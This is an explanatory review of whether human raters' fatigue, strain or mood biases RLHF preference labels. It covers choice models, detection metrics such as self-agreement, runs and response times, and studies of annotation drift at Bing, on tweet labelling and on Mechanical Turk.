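# Signs of rater fatigue and other state effects in preference data: drift over a session, over calendar time and across prompt topics

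## What is rater state bias, and how could it enter preference data?

Rater state bias is a suspected flaw in the data that developers use to train AI language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a well-established training method, developers pay people, known as raters or annotators, to read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A rater's temporary condition, such as tiredness, strain or low mood, might push those choices in a consistent direction. The data would then reflect the rater's condition as well as the responses, and a model trained on them could pick up both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out this hypothesis in a 2026 paper, revised that September.

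### From one comparison to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to 21 language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice together make up a preference label.

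The label doesn't record the reason for the choice. The rater may have cared about the correct name, liked the caveat, or just liked the longer answer. In this case one response was plainly wrong (Zuma left office in 2018), and even a very tired rater would probably not prefer it. Many comparisons are much closer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, shows two ChatGPT responses so similar that any choice between them is bound to be noisy.

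Raters often have more than two options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, participants saw two responses side by side and chose from five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Lambert notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale with no ties, but reduced each answer to A or B for training.

Nobody can ask a person about every response a language model produces in training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

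$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $r$ is the score. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. This means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

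The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so preference labels can show how much better one response is than another, but not how good either one is.

Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Newer methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same labels, so a fault in the labels can reach the language model either way.

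### One stable preference, plus noise

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency in raters' choices. When one response's score is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts that raters will still pick the weaker response about 27% of the time. But the scores depend only on the prompt and the response, so the model doesn't account for who is judging, when they are judging, or how many hours they have been working.

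Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, write that RLHF assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that pooling many labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They think the first two assumptions are often false. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair scored by a single person, 136 had scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

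Rater state bias is less worrying than it might seem, at least for pairwise choices, because changed answers are weak evidence of anything beyond ordinary noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Leaving ties aside, a rater whose state never changes and who picks a given response with probability 0.8 each time would also repeat an earlier choice $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. The participants repeated themselves more often where they had first called a response "much" better (34 of 46) than "slightly" better (17 of 29), as the standard model predicts. The changes would show rater state bias only if they leaned in a direction and lined up with the rater's condition.

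Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This is a difference between people, and it doesn't show that anyone's judgement shifted while they worked. The team also found that raters' demographics, ideology, psychology and behaviour explained almost none of the inconsistency. Either a temporary state in the rater or random noise could produce that result.

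Doubts about the stability of human preferences predate the 2026 hypothesis. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) pointed out that reinforcement learning was developed for stable rewards, while human preferences keep drifting with experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue among the things that alter human judgements and "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, among the common sources of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk go further, proposing that strain shifts preferences in a particular direction and that many raters may shift together.

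### The hypothesis and its terms

A *rater state shift* is a change in what a rater prefers under sustained stressful or distressing conditions. The *rater state confound* is the resulting distortion in the recorded labels, which then reflect the rater's condition as well as the quality of the responses. *Correlated rater state bias* arises when raters who share an employer, a schedule and exposure to upsetting material shift in the same direction at the same time. The paper reserves "rater state bias" for the part of the distortion that remains after the labels are pooled and ends up in the learned preference signal. The term is also used more loosely for any systematic shift in the labels that comes from the rater's state rather than the responses, and this wider sense is more useful for inspecting a dataset.

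In Bradley-Terry terms, the change is to let the scores depend on a state $s$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, s) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,s) - r(x,y_2,s)\big)$$

A preference label depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a rater whose bad mood lowered both scores equally would still choose the same response. To affect the data, a rater's state has to change how the responses compare, for example by making a long answer more tedious to read or a comforting one more appealing.

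A reward model has no input for $s$, since developers rarely have anything to put there. What it can fit is the average over whatever states the raters happened to be in:

$$\bar{p}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_s q(s)\, P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, s)$$

where $q(s)$ is the share of labels that raters gave in state $s$. In the simplest version there are just two states, normal and shifted. If $p_0$ is the normal probability of preferring a response, $f$ the share of labels from the shifted state and $\delta$ the change in probability in that state, the average is $p_0 + f\delta$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let $\delta$ vary with the prompt and expect it to be near zero for most ordinary ones. As an illustration they suppose that one label in five comes from the shifted state and that the shift is 15 percentage points, which moves the pooled preference by 3 points. (Whether 3 points would matter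 to a trained model is a separate question.)

A reward model trained on labels from raters in different states fits the average of their preference probabilities, not the average of their scores, and the two averages can rank responses differently. Suppose 80% of the labels come from raters in their normal state, who favor response A by a score difference of 1, and 20% come from strained raters, who favor B by 5. Averaging the scores puts B ahead by 0.2. Averaging the probabilities has A winning 59% of the time, so the reward model scores A higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the alternatives on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same connection for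 disagreement between raters. For rater state, this means that an extreme reaction in a strained state cannot count for more than its share of the labels, so the effect of a state depends heavily on how common it is.

A large dataset averages out errors that point in different directions. But if rater state shifts labels mostly one way, collecting more labels under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. This holds even when raters shift independently of one another. Correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift, but it reduces the number of effectively independent judgements, which makes the shift harder to measure.

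### State, trait and the two routes in

Raters also differ in lasting traits, such as their beliefs, background, first language and taste for short answers. These stay much the same over a working day, while states such as fatigue come and go. Comparing a rater's early labels with their later ones therefore holds traits fixed while letting the state vary. Traits and states also need different remedies. Hiring a broader mix of people dilutes the influence of any one group's beliefs, but it does little about fatigue if everyone works the same long shift on the same material.

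Whether a choice influenced by fatigue counts as an error depends on what raters were asked to do. If developers give them a written rubric, a choice that departs from it is a mistake. Error is harder to define when developers want personal opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries who were told to follow their own views rather than an external standard. A tired rater who picks the shorter answer may sincerely prefer it at that moment. The choice can still be a source of bias, because developers want to know what people prefer in general, and choices made in the last hour of a hard shift may not reflect that.

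Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways strain could affect preference labels. In the carryover route, a rater does safety labelling, which can mean reading and classifying violent or abusive text, and is still affected by it during a later preference task. In the direct route, the preference task itself is distressing because some of its prompts concern self-harm, abuse or crisis. An audit would need different records for each route. Carryover effects should vary with a rater's past assignments, while the effects of direct exposure should appear within a session as the share of sensitive prompts among recent items rises.

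There is little evidence for the direct route and even less for carryover. Journalists and researchers have documented severe strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but there is seldom public information on whether the same people also compared responses, or in what order they did the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this.

### What a preference record contains

Some preference datasets contain almost no information about the rater. In the comparisons Anthropic released for research, each line consists of two texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Other datasets include more detail. MultiPref has four judgements on each of 10,461 comparisons, from a pool of 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it also includes the strength of each preference and lets researchers group comparisons by annotator. A public copy of PRISM, *prism alignment*,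 includes a user identifier, a date and time, and the length of each conversation.

Even these fields give limited information about a rater's state. PRISM's conversation times run from about 73 seconds to 286 minutes. Somebody who took 286 minutes had probably left the screen for part of it, but the duration alone doesn't show for how long. Preference datasets usually lack any record of breaks, the rater's total workload that day, or what the rater had read beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets also have no repeated items or time data suitable for checking whether raters are consistent. Companies may hold better logs. Lambert observes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and lists the influence of their workplace as an open question.

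So an audit has to work from indirect signs. Gaps between timestamps can suggest where a session began and ended, and the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's last few dozen items can stand in for exposure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that rater state bias, if it exists, would leave three patterns in the labels:

- Drift with time on task: labels from late in a session should differ from early ones, even on comparable pairs of responses.
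- Calendar drift: the distribution of labels should move over days, weeks or months, perhaps abruptly when a change in working conditions reaches many raters at once.
- Variation by topic: the shift should be larger on distressing prompts, where the paper expects strained raters to favour emotionally validating responses.

None of these patterns would show what caused it. According to the paper, the hypothesis is weaker if labels stay stable, or if the drift disappears once an analyst accounts for prompt topics, model versions and rubric changes.

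The paper offers the hypothesis, a set of predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements of preference raters. The plan's pilot study would test whether the predicted emotional style can be measured reliably in the responses of three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, to 200 prompts. A positive result would not show whether tired or distressed raters caused that style. The prediction that concerns raters most directly is that their preference for validating responses grows with cumulative exposure to disturbing content. Testing it requires rater-level records that companies have not published.

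## What would a change in the rater do to the labels?

When a labelling tool places the two responses left and right at random, a rater can tire without moving the left-right split away from 50:50. The better response appears on the left in about half of the comparisons, so a careful rater who usually picks it chooses left about half the time. An exhausted rater picks it less often but can still choose left about half the time, as would someone flipping a coin.

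Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, asked 30 people to choose between pairs of AI-generated images, with sides assigned at random. Participants chose the left image 50.1% of the time. They also rated their confidence, which was low for about one choice in six, a fact that could not be inferred from the left-right split.

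An analyst therefore has to measure drift against something known about the responses, such as which is better, longer or warmer, or which refuses the request.

### A choice model with three parts

Liu and colleagues show that if a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, fitting a reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Letting the weights change over time turns this into a model of a changing rater:

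$$\log\frac{P_t(\text{left})}{P_t(\text{right})} = \alpha_t\,\Delta u + \beta_t + \gamma_t\,\Delta z$$

The subscript $t$ is either time on task or the date. $\Delta u$ is the left response's quality minus the right response's, and $\Delta z$ is the same difference for some other feature, such as length or warmth. The rater's discrimination, $\alpha_t$, is how strongly their choices follow quality. $\beta_t$ is a bias towards the left side of the screen (or the right, if negative), and $\gamma_t$ is a preference for the feature beyond its contribution to quality.

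*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contains a similar regression with fixed weights. The regression has twelve features, including the number of headings and the relevance of personal details, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of participants' clear preferences.

The quality scores need to come from a source other than the labels being checked, such as expert verdicts or factual checks. If all the raters have drifted towards warm responses and an analyst estimates quality from their labels, warm responses will get higher quality scores because of the drift.

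A rater who picks the better response 80% of the time has log-odds of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ of doing so. If fatigue halves the rater's discrimination, the log-odds fall to 0.69 and the rater picks the better response 67% of the time. If the better response is on the left in 50 of 100 comparisons, the rater chooses left about 50 times whether rested (40 + 10) or tired (about 33 + 17).

The table compares this with the other two kinds of change. Every pair has the same quality gap as before. One response in each pair is warmer, and warmth is unrelated to quality or side.

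| Change in the rater | Better response chosen | Left response chosen | Warmer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Discrimination halves | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Lean of 0.5 to the left | 79% | 58% | 50% |
| Taste of 0.4 for warmth | 79% | 50% | 56% |

Checking accuracy would reveal the loss of discrimination but would barely show the other two changes. The parts also interact. If a rater has a constant lean of 0.5 and discrimination halves, the share of left choices rises from 58% to 61%, because quality now does less to offset the lean. Someone who tracked only the share of left choices would wrongly conclude that the lean had grown.

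### Lost signal and directional shift

If raters become worse at discriminating between responses, every preference moves towards 50% without crossing it. The better response still wins on average, so an analyst with enough labels could recover the right order. A change in taste, however, can reverse the order on close pairs. Suppose raters normally prefer response A to response B 57% of the time, a lead of 0.3 in log-odds. If B is warmer and raters develop a taste for warmth that shifts the log-odds by 0.4 in its favour, they will prefer A only 47.5% of the time.

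A drop in discrimination is easy to confuse with a change in taste. If the longer response is the better one in 70% of pairs, the rested rater from the example picks the longer response 62% of the time, and halving the rater's discrimination lowers this to 57%. The rater's attitude to length hasn't changed, but the drop looks like a growing taste for brevity. Restricting the comparison to pairs of equal quality removes the problem. In those pairs, a rater with no taste for warmth picks the warmer response half the time, and one with a taste of 0.4 picks it 60% of the time.

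The 2026 hypothesis is mainly about taste, since it predicts that strained raters lean towards validating responses. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose several ways to measure how validating a text is. One is the ratio $(V+1)/(R+1)$, where $V$ counts sentences that affirm the user's feelings and $R$ counts sentences that redirect the user to coping strategies or outside help. A reply with five affirming sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3, and a reply with one affirming sentence and three redirecting sentences scores 0.5. They designed the ratio for testing finished models, but an analyst could compute it for both responses in a preference pair and use the difference as $\Delta z$.

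### What the labels can show

The most direct measure of taste is the *choice rate by feature*, which is how often a rater picks the response with more of some feature when the two responses are about equal in quality. Strain might raise the rate for validating responses, and tiredness might raise it for short ones. A change in the responses can also shift the rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a single language model wrote both responses in each pair, one using the participant's personal details and one without them. Each model received the same instructions, but participants preferred the personalised version in 48.1% of pairs from Claude Opus 5 and 30.7% of pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a project switched from Claude to Gemini halfway through, its choice rate for personalised responses could drop by about 17 points with no change in its raters.

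The *share of ties or weak preferences* is the proportion of answers such as "about the same" or "slightly better". Fatigue should raise it, since a tie spares the rater from deciding. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review of survey research that questions the same people many times, describes a small interview study in which participants coped with the burden by answering quickly and gave more neutral answers over time. But closer pairs also produce more ties. In the personalisation study, ties made up 9.8% of answers for Gemini's pairs and 21.1% for GPT-5.2's.

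Raters who give scores or use a scale with several steps may start to use less of the range. An analyst can track this *narrowing* with the standard deviation of a rater's answers over, say, 50 items, or with the share of answers at the rater's most common value. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* applied both statistics to mood surveys. In the 1.2% of surveys with the least spread, students gave nearly the same answer to "anxious" and "relaxed", so they probably weren't reading closely. Answers can also become more uniform over months. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness*, which pooled several studies of this kind, found that variance fell as the studies went on, although people kept responding at the same rate. Narrowing among preference raters has at least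 two harmless explanations: the responses they rate may have become more alike, or a supervisor may have told them to save the ends of the scale for extreme cases.

A *run* is an unbroken string of identical labels, in the order the rater submitted them. In a study of three people labelling Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, 2026) treat lengthening runs as a sign that a labeller is on autopilot. Runs also occur by chance, and their expected length depends on how common each label is. If successive labels are independent and label $k$ has share $p_k$, the mean run length is about $1/(1-\sum_k p_k^2)$. The mean is 2.0 for two equally common labels and 2.4 for a 70:30 split, so a batch of mostly negative tweets would lengthen runs even if the labeller were attentive.

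Randomly placing responses on the left or right makes runs more informative in preference data, because nothing in the responses can then cause a long string of "left" choices. A steady lean to one side still lengthens runs a little. Runs can also show behaviour that the overall split misses. For example, a rater who clicks left 20 times and then right 20 times has a 50:50 split.

Even so, long runs are a weak sign of carelessness. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) had people complete a personality questionnaire twice and told some of them to answer carelessly the second time. Some were careless only on the last third, which is the closest parallel to tiring late in a session. For this group, in the last of the five experiments, the longest run distinguished a careless questionnaire from a careful one 59% of the time, compared with 50%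 for guessing. The figure was 68% for average time per item and 81% for the consistency of a person's answers to related questions. Low variability, the survey version of narrowing, did no better than chance. The participants were careless on instruction, though, and real fatigue may look different.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

*Self-agreement* is the share of repeated pairs on which a rater picks the same response both times. For the rater in the example, expected self-agreement is 68% if discrimination stays steady, 60% if it halves between the first and second showings, and 56% if it is halved at both. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses self-agreement as a basis for paying annotators. Self-agreement is often a better measure of their quality than agreement with an expert, especially on close pairs, presumably because good raters and experts often differ on those.

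Asking a rater to judge the same pair twice costs money, and a rater who remembers the first answer may just give it again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) avoids both problems by looking for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rater who guessed on every pair would produce a circle in a quarter of triples. A careful rater can also produce one by judging each pair on a different criterion.

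Fatigue should lower self-agreement, but so should harder comparisons. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found that people contradicted their own earlier choices more often when the options, such as lotteries or delayed payments, were harder to compare. If the harder pairs come late in the day, the drop in self-agreement will look like fatigue. Repeating the same anchor items early and late avoids this problem. Long tasks also don't always make people less consistent. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), an economics experiment, participants' choices did not become less consistent as the experiment went on.

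*Agreement with others* is the share of items on which a rater's label matches another rater's, or the majority's. Because some matches occur by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label. Kappa can collapse when one label dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements, but the expected agreement was 97.77%, so kappa came out at −0.01. A change in the mix of items could therefore produce a fall in kappa that has nothing to do with the raters.

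Fatigue that affects raters independently should reduce their agreement, as would more closely matched pairs or a new rule that people interpret differently, but a shift that raters share can increase it. If two raters both acquire a taste of 0.4 for warmth, their agreement on evenly matched pairs rises from 50% to 52%. This is why Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that quality checks based on agreement wouldn't remove a bias that raters share.

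### Time per item

The usual measure of *time per item* is the gap between one submission and the next. Gaps include breaks, so *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) dropped times unusually far from the median. After that, a simple choice between two long responses took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. Dropping outliers makes sense for estimating costs, but it may discard some of the evidence for fatigue, since tired people also take longer when they lose their place or their attention drifts.

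Raw times mostly reflect how much there is to read. In MultiPref, *ResponseRank* found a typical within-rater correlation of 0.47 between time and text length, but only −0.08 between time and how strongly raters agreed on the pair. It is fairer to compare seconds per word within one rater.

Fatigue may slow raters down instead of speeding them up. In *Effects of mental fatigue on basketball decision-making and visual search behavior*, mentally fatigued participants took longer to make decisions about video clips, with no significant loss of accuracy.

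The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology, allows for both. Evidence for the two options accumulates noisily until it reaches a barrier on one side, and the person then chooses. As *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets it out, the rate of accumulation, $v$, reflects the strength of the preference, and the height of the barrier, $k$, reflects the person's caution. (There is also a fixed time for taking in the question.) In the simplest version, the log-odds of choosing the better option and the mean decision time are

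$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 2kv, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{k}{v}\tanh(kv)$$

Ignoring the times leaves the Bradley-Terry model, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out.

Halving either $v$ or $k$ takes the rater in the example from 80% to 67%. If $v$ halves, perhaps because a tired person absorbs less from each line, the average decision takes 11% longer. If $k$ halves, because a bored person settles for less evidence, it takes 72% less time. The labels would look the same in both cases. Changes in $v$ and $k$ can also cancel out in the timing data, a problem that *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* discusses for phone surveys, so steady times don't prove that the rater hasn't changed.

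Practice is the main harmless reason raters speed up. Möckel, Beste and Wascher (2015), in *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection*, kept people on one simple task for more than three hours and attributed the early changes to training and adaptation. The tweet labellers in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study went from about 20 seconds per label to under 9. They sped up most while agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. That looks more like practice followed by a separate problem than like haste making the labels worse.

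Speed also varies a lot between competent people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the data from one very fast rater, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. Removing that data would have moved the overall results by less than 2 percentage points.

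### What reading traces add

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how raters spent their time on each item, which the total time per item doesn't show. Three people judged each of 1,000 preference pairs in an interface that blurred all the text except what lay under the mouse pointer. The pointer's path therefore shows roughly what each person read, in what order and for how long.

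People re-read a section in 54% of trials, most often in the response they went on to choose. They also tended to skip the ends of responses, particularly the end of the one they rejected. People who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both groups read almost the same share of the words (57% and 58%).

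Such traces could help when the labels fit more than one explanation. If a rater's self-agreement falls late in a session, and the rater now skips large parts of both responses and seldom goes back, reduced effort is a plausible cause. If the rater reads as much as before but goes back more often, the pairs have probably become harder. Skipping alone is weak evidence of reduced effort, because a good reader can stop halfway through a response that is obviously worse.

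Eye tracking gives some support for separating hesitation from slowness. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people switched their gaze between the two images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times per second when it was high. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category.

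Mouse and gaze traces need to be interpreted as carefully as response times. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of online workers as they read chatbot responses. The workers read the left response faster than the right one, and the mouse followed the eyes closely only when a response was long enough to need scrolling. If responses get longer during a project, the traces will therefore change even with no change in the raters.

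So far these recordings provide little evidence about fatigue. Each participant in de Langis and colleagues' study judged only ten pairs, and the team didn't compare early pairs with late ones. It also discarded any stop of more than four seconds on a single word to remove moments of distraction, which would be worth keeping in a study of tired raters.

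## Do judgements drift with time on task?

Judgements drift within a working session in some kinds of rating work. The drift is usually small, and in some large datasets it disappears when analysts compare only similar cases. Almost all of this evidence comes from people who rated search results, labelled tweets and images, graded coursework or assessed patients by phone, rather than from preference raters.

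Most of these jobs involve scoring one item at a time, so the results apply only partly to choices between two responses. A general rise or fall in scores would cancel out in such a choice, but the effect would remain if raters became worse at telling responses apart or their tastes changed.

### Search raters at Bing

The most direct evidence comes from *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), which analysed several hundred thousand labels from Microsoft's routine testing of the Bing search engine. The raters, whom Microsoft calls judges, worked on its in-house crowdsourcing platform, the Universal Human Relevance System. They saw a search query and a web page, and rated the page on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

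Conditions at Bing should have kept fatigue effects small. Judges had to read tens of pages of guidelines and pass a qualifying test, and auditors checked their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. Within a session, the platform shuffled the queries and pages available at the time, so later items shouldn't have been systematically better than earlier ones. A session was any run of labels from one judge without a break of more than an hour. Other cutoffs, from 30 minutes to several hours, made little difference.

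Within a session, scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, or 0.013 points per label. The two figures agree if a judge rated about 84 pages an hour. The statistical model gave each judge a separate baseline, so the rise shouldn't just reflect generous judges working longer sessions. The gap between consecutive scores also shrank by 0.016 points per label. The time per label fell by 0.16 seconds with each label, or about 13 seconds over an hour at that pace.

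Thomas and colleagues think mental fatigue is the most likely cause of the rise in scores. Judges had to check several qualities of each page, such as expertise and geographic fit, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate. Practice could explain why judges got faster, but not obviously why their scores converged on "good". The team also acknowledges that the interface may have made good scores easier to click. Other effects in the same data don't explain the rise. Judges scored a website 0.5 points higher each time they saw it again, but familiarity was almost unrelated to time in the session. The first score in a session influenced later ones, but this effect faded after about ten labels.

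The fatigue explanation has two weak points. The session analysis had no independent measure of page quality, so it can't show that later scores were less accurate. Scores also rose as people worked longer during the day but fell as they worked longer overnight, so if fatigue caused both trends, its effect on scores has no fixed direction.

A three-hour session would raise scores by about 3 points. Judges' baselines ranged from 7 to 79, so nobody would notice the rise in one person's work. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so the drift could distort a comparison if judges rated one version's results early and the other's late.

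In preference data the rise would mostly cancel out. The narrowing is more worrying, because if judges had come to see pages as more alike, they would also have found it harder to choose between two pages side by side. But they may just have got used to using fewer points on the scale.

Bing also collects side-by-side comparisons, in which judges choose between two pages of search results. In one test, 1,000 untrained judges compared two pages that were identical except for one's neon green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right, a lean of about 0.3 to the left in the choice model above. Experienced judges were much less affected. Across more than 50,000 labels on about 5,000 pairs, being on the left raised a page's share by about 2%, a lean of roughly 0.04.

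These figures pool labels from all points in a session, so they give a baseline for side bias but are not evidence of fatigue. If an experienced rater's lean towards the left response grew from 0.04 to 0.3 by late in the day, that would be a large change, even though their share of left choices on evenly matched pairs would rise only from 51% to 57%.

### Tweets that kept their places

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues analysed labels from 908 people in the United States. They split 3,000 tweets into 60 batches of 50. Each person judged one batch for hate speech and offensive language, and 15 people labelled each batch. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The team suggests fatigue or boredom as a possible cause.

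The design has a flaw, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge. The tweets were in random order within each batch, but all 15 people saw them in the same order. The same 60 tweets were therefore always in position 50, and another 60 were always in position 1. If the shuffle happened to put milder tweets later, the labels would decline even if nobody got tired. Neither recruiting more people nor controlling statistically for each tweet would solve this, because each tweet appears in only one position.

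The published standard errors don't seem to allow for this. For the hate speech labels, the standard error of the slope is 0.00015 per position. That is what the textbook formula gives if all 44,550 labels are independent:

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_x\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}}{14.4\,\sqrt{44{,}550}} \approx 0.00015$$

Here $p$ is the share of hateful labels, $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the positions 1 to 50, and $N$ is the number of labels. The figure for offensive language, 0.00016, matches in the same way. But the labels aren't independent, because people judging the same tweet tend to agree. If the intraclass correlation between labels on the same tweet is $\rho$, and each tweet has $m$ labels, the design effect is

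$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and the standard error should be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. On average $m$ was 14.85. The table shows how far each slope is from zero, in standard errors, for several assumed correlations. By convention, a result needs to be about 2 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant.

| Assumed correlation within a tweet | Standard error grows by | Hateful | Offensive |
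|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.0× | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.5× | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3× | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8× | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The hate speech result stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.2, and the offensive language result at about 0.5. Correlations of 0.3 or more are plausible for labels like these, so the evidence for drift is weak for the hate speech labels and moderate at best for the offensive language labels.

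The same experiment allows a comparison that the fixed order can't affect. In one version of the task, people judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. Another version reversed the two passes. So some people judged the tweets for hate speech on their first pass, and others did so on their second, after 50 earlier judgements. Based on the team's fitted lines, people called 33.4% of tweets hateful on a first pass and 32.0% on a second. For offensive language, the figures were 58.8% and 54.4%. Both differences are in the direction expected from fatigue, but people on their second pass had also just answered a different question about every tweet, which could have changed their answers too.

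A cleaner design shows every item in every position. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) did this with five items, giving each of the 120 possible orders to two of its 240 workers. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. The paper attributes this to people starting cautiously and spreading their scores out as they learn the range. This widening is the opposite of the narrowing at Bing, and with only five items it can't be fatigue. The first few judgements of a session are therefore a poor baseline for measuring later fatigue.

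### Steady accuracy and changing taste

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known evidence against fatigue among online workers. The researchers studied about nine million annotations of images by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images, wrote questions and answers, or checked whether those questions and answers were right. The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work, and compared each person's work at the start of their time on the project with their work at the end.

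Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. The checkers seem to have improved with practice, as their agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0% while their time per check fell by about a quarter, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

The workers don't seem to have been aiming for the minimum either. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues required 96% accuracy for work to be accepted in two groups and 70% in two others. They told only one group at each threshold what it was. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. Many workers who knew about the 96% threshold and fell short of it left the task instead of changing how they worked.

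These results are evidence against a gradual decline over weeks, but they provide little evidence about changes within a session. Someone halfway through their time on the project might have just started work that day or been working for hours, and the averages mix the two. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which people on a fixed shift can't do.

Steady accuracy on factual tasks is also weak evidence that a rater's preferences are steady. In the earlier worked example, a rater who started to favour warm responses still picked the better response 79% of the time, down from 80%. The image descriptions also became more repetitive, with the share of two-word phrases that a worker didn't repeat across consecutive tasks falling from 82.4% to 78.4%. About 7% of the writers drifted into stock sentences that would suit almost any image. Those sentences were still true, so the change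 didn't show up in the accuracy figures. A preference rater could likewise start to favour short or agreeable responses without making more factual mistakes.

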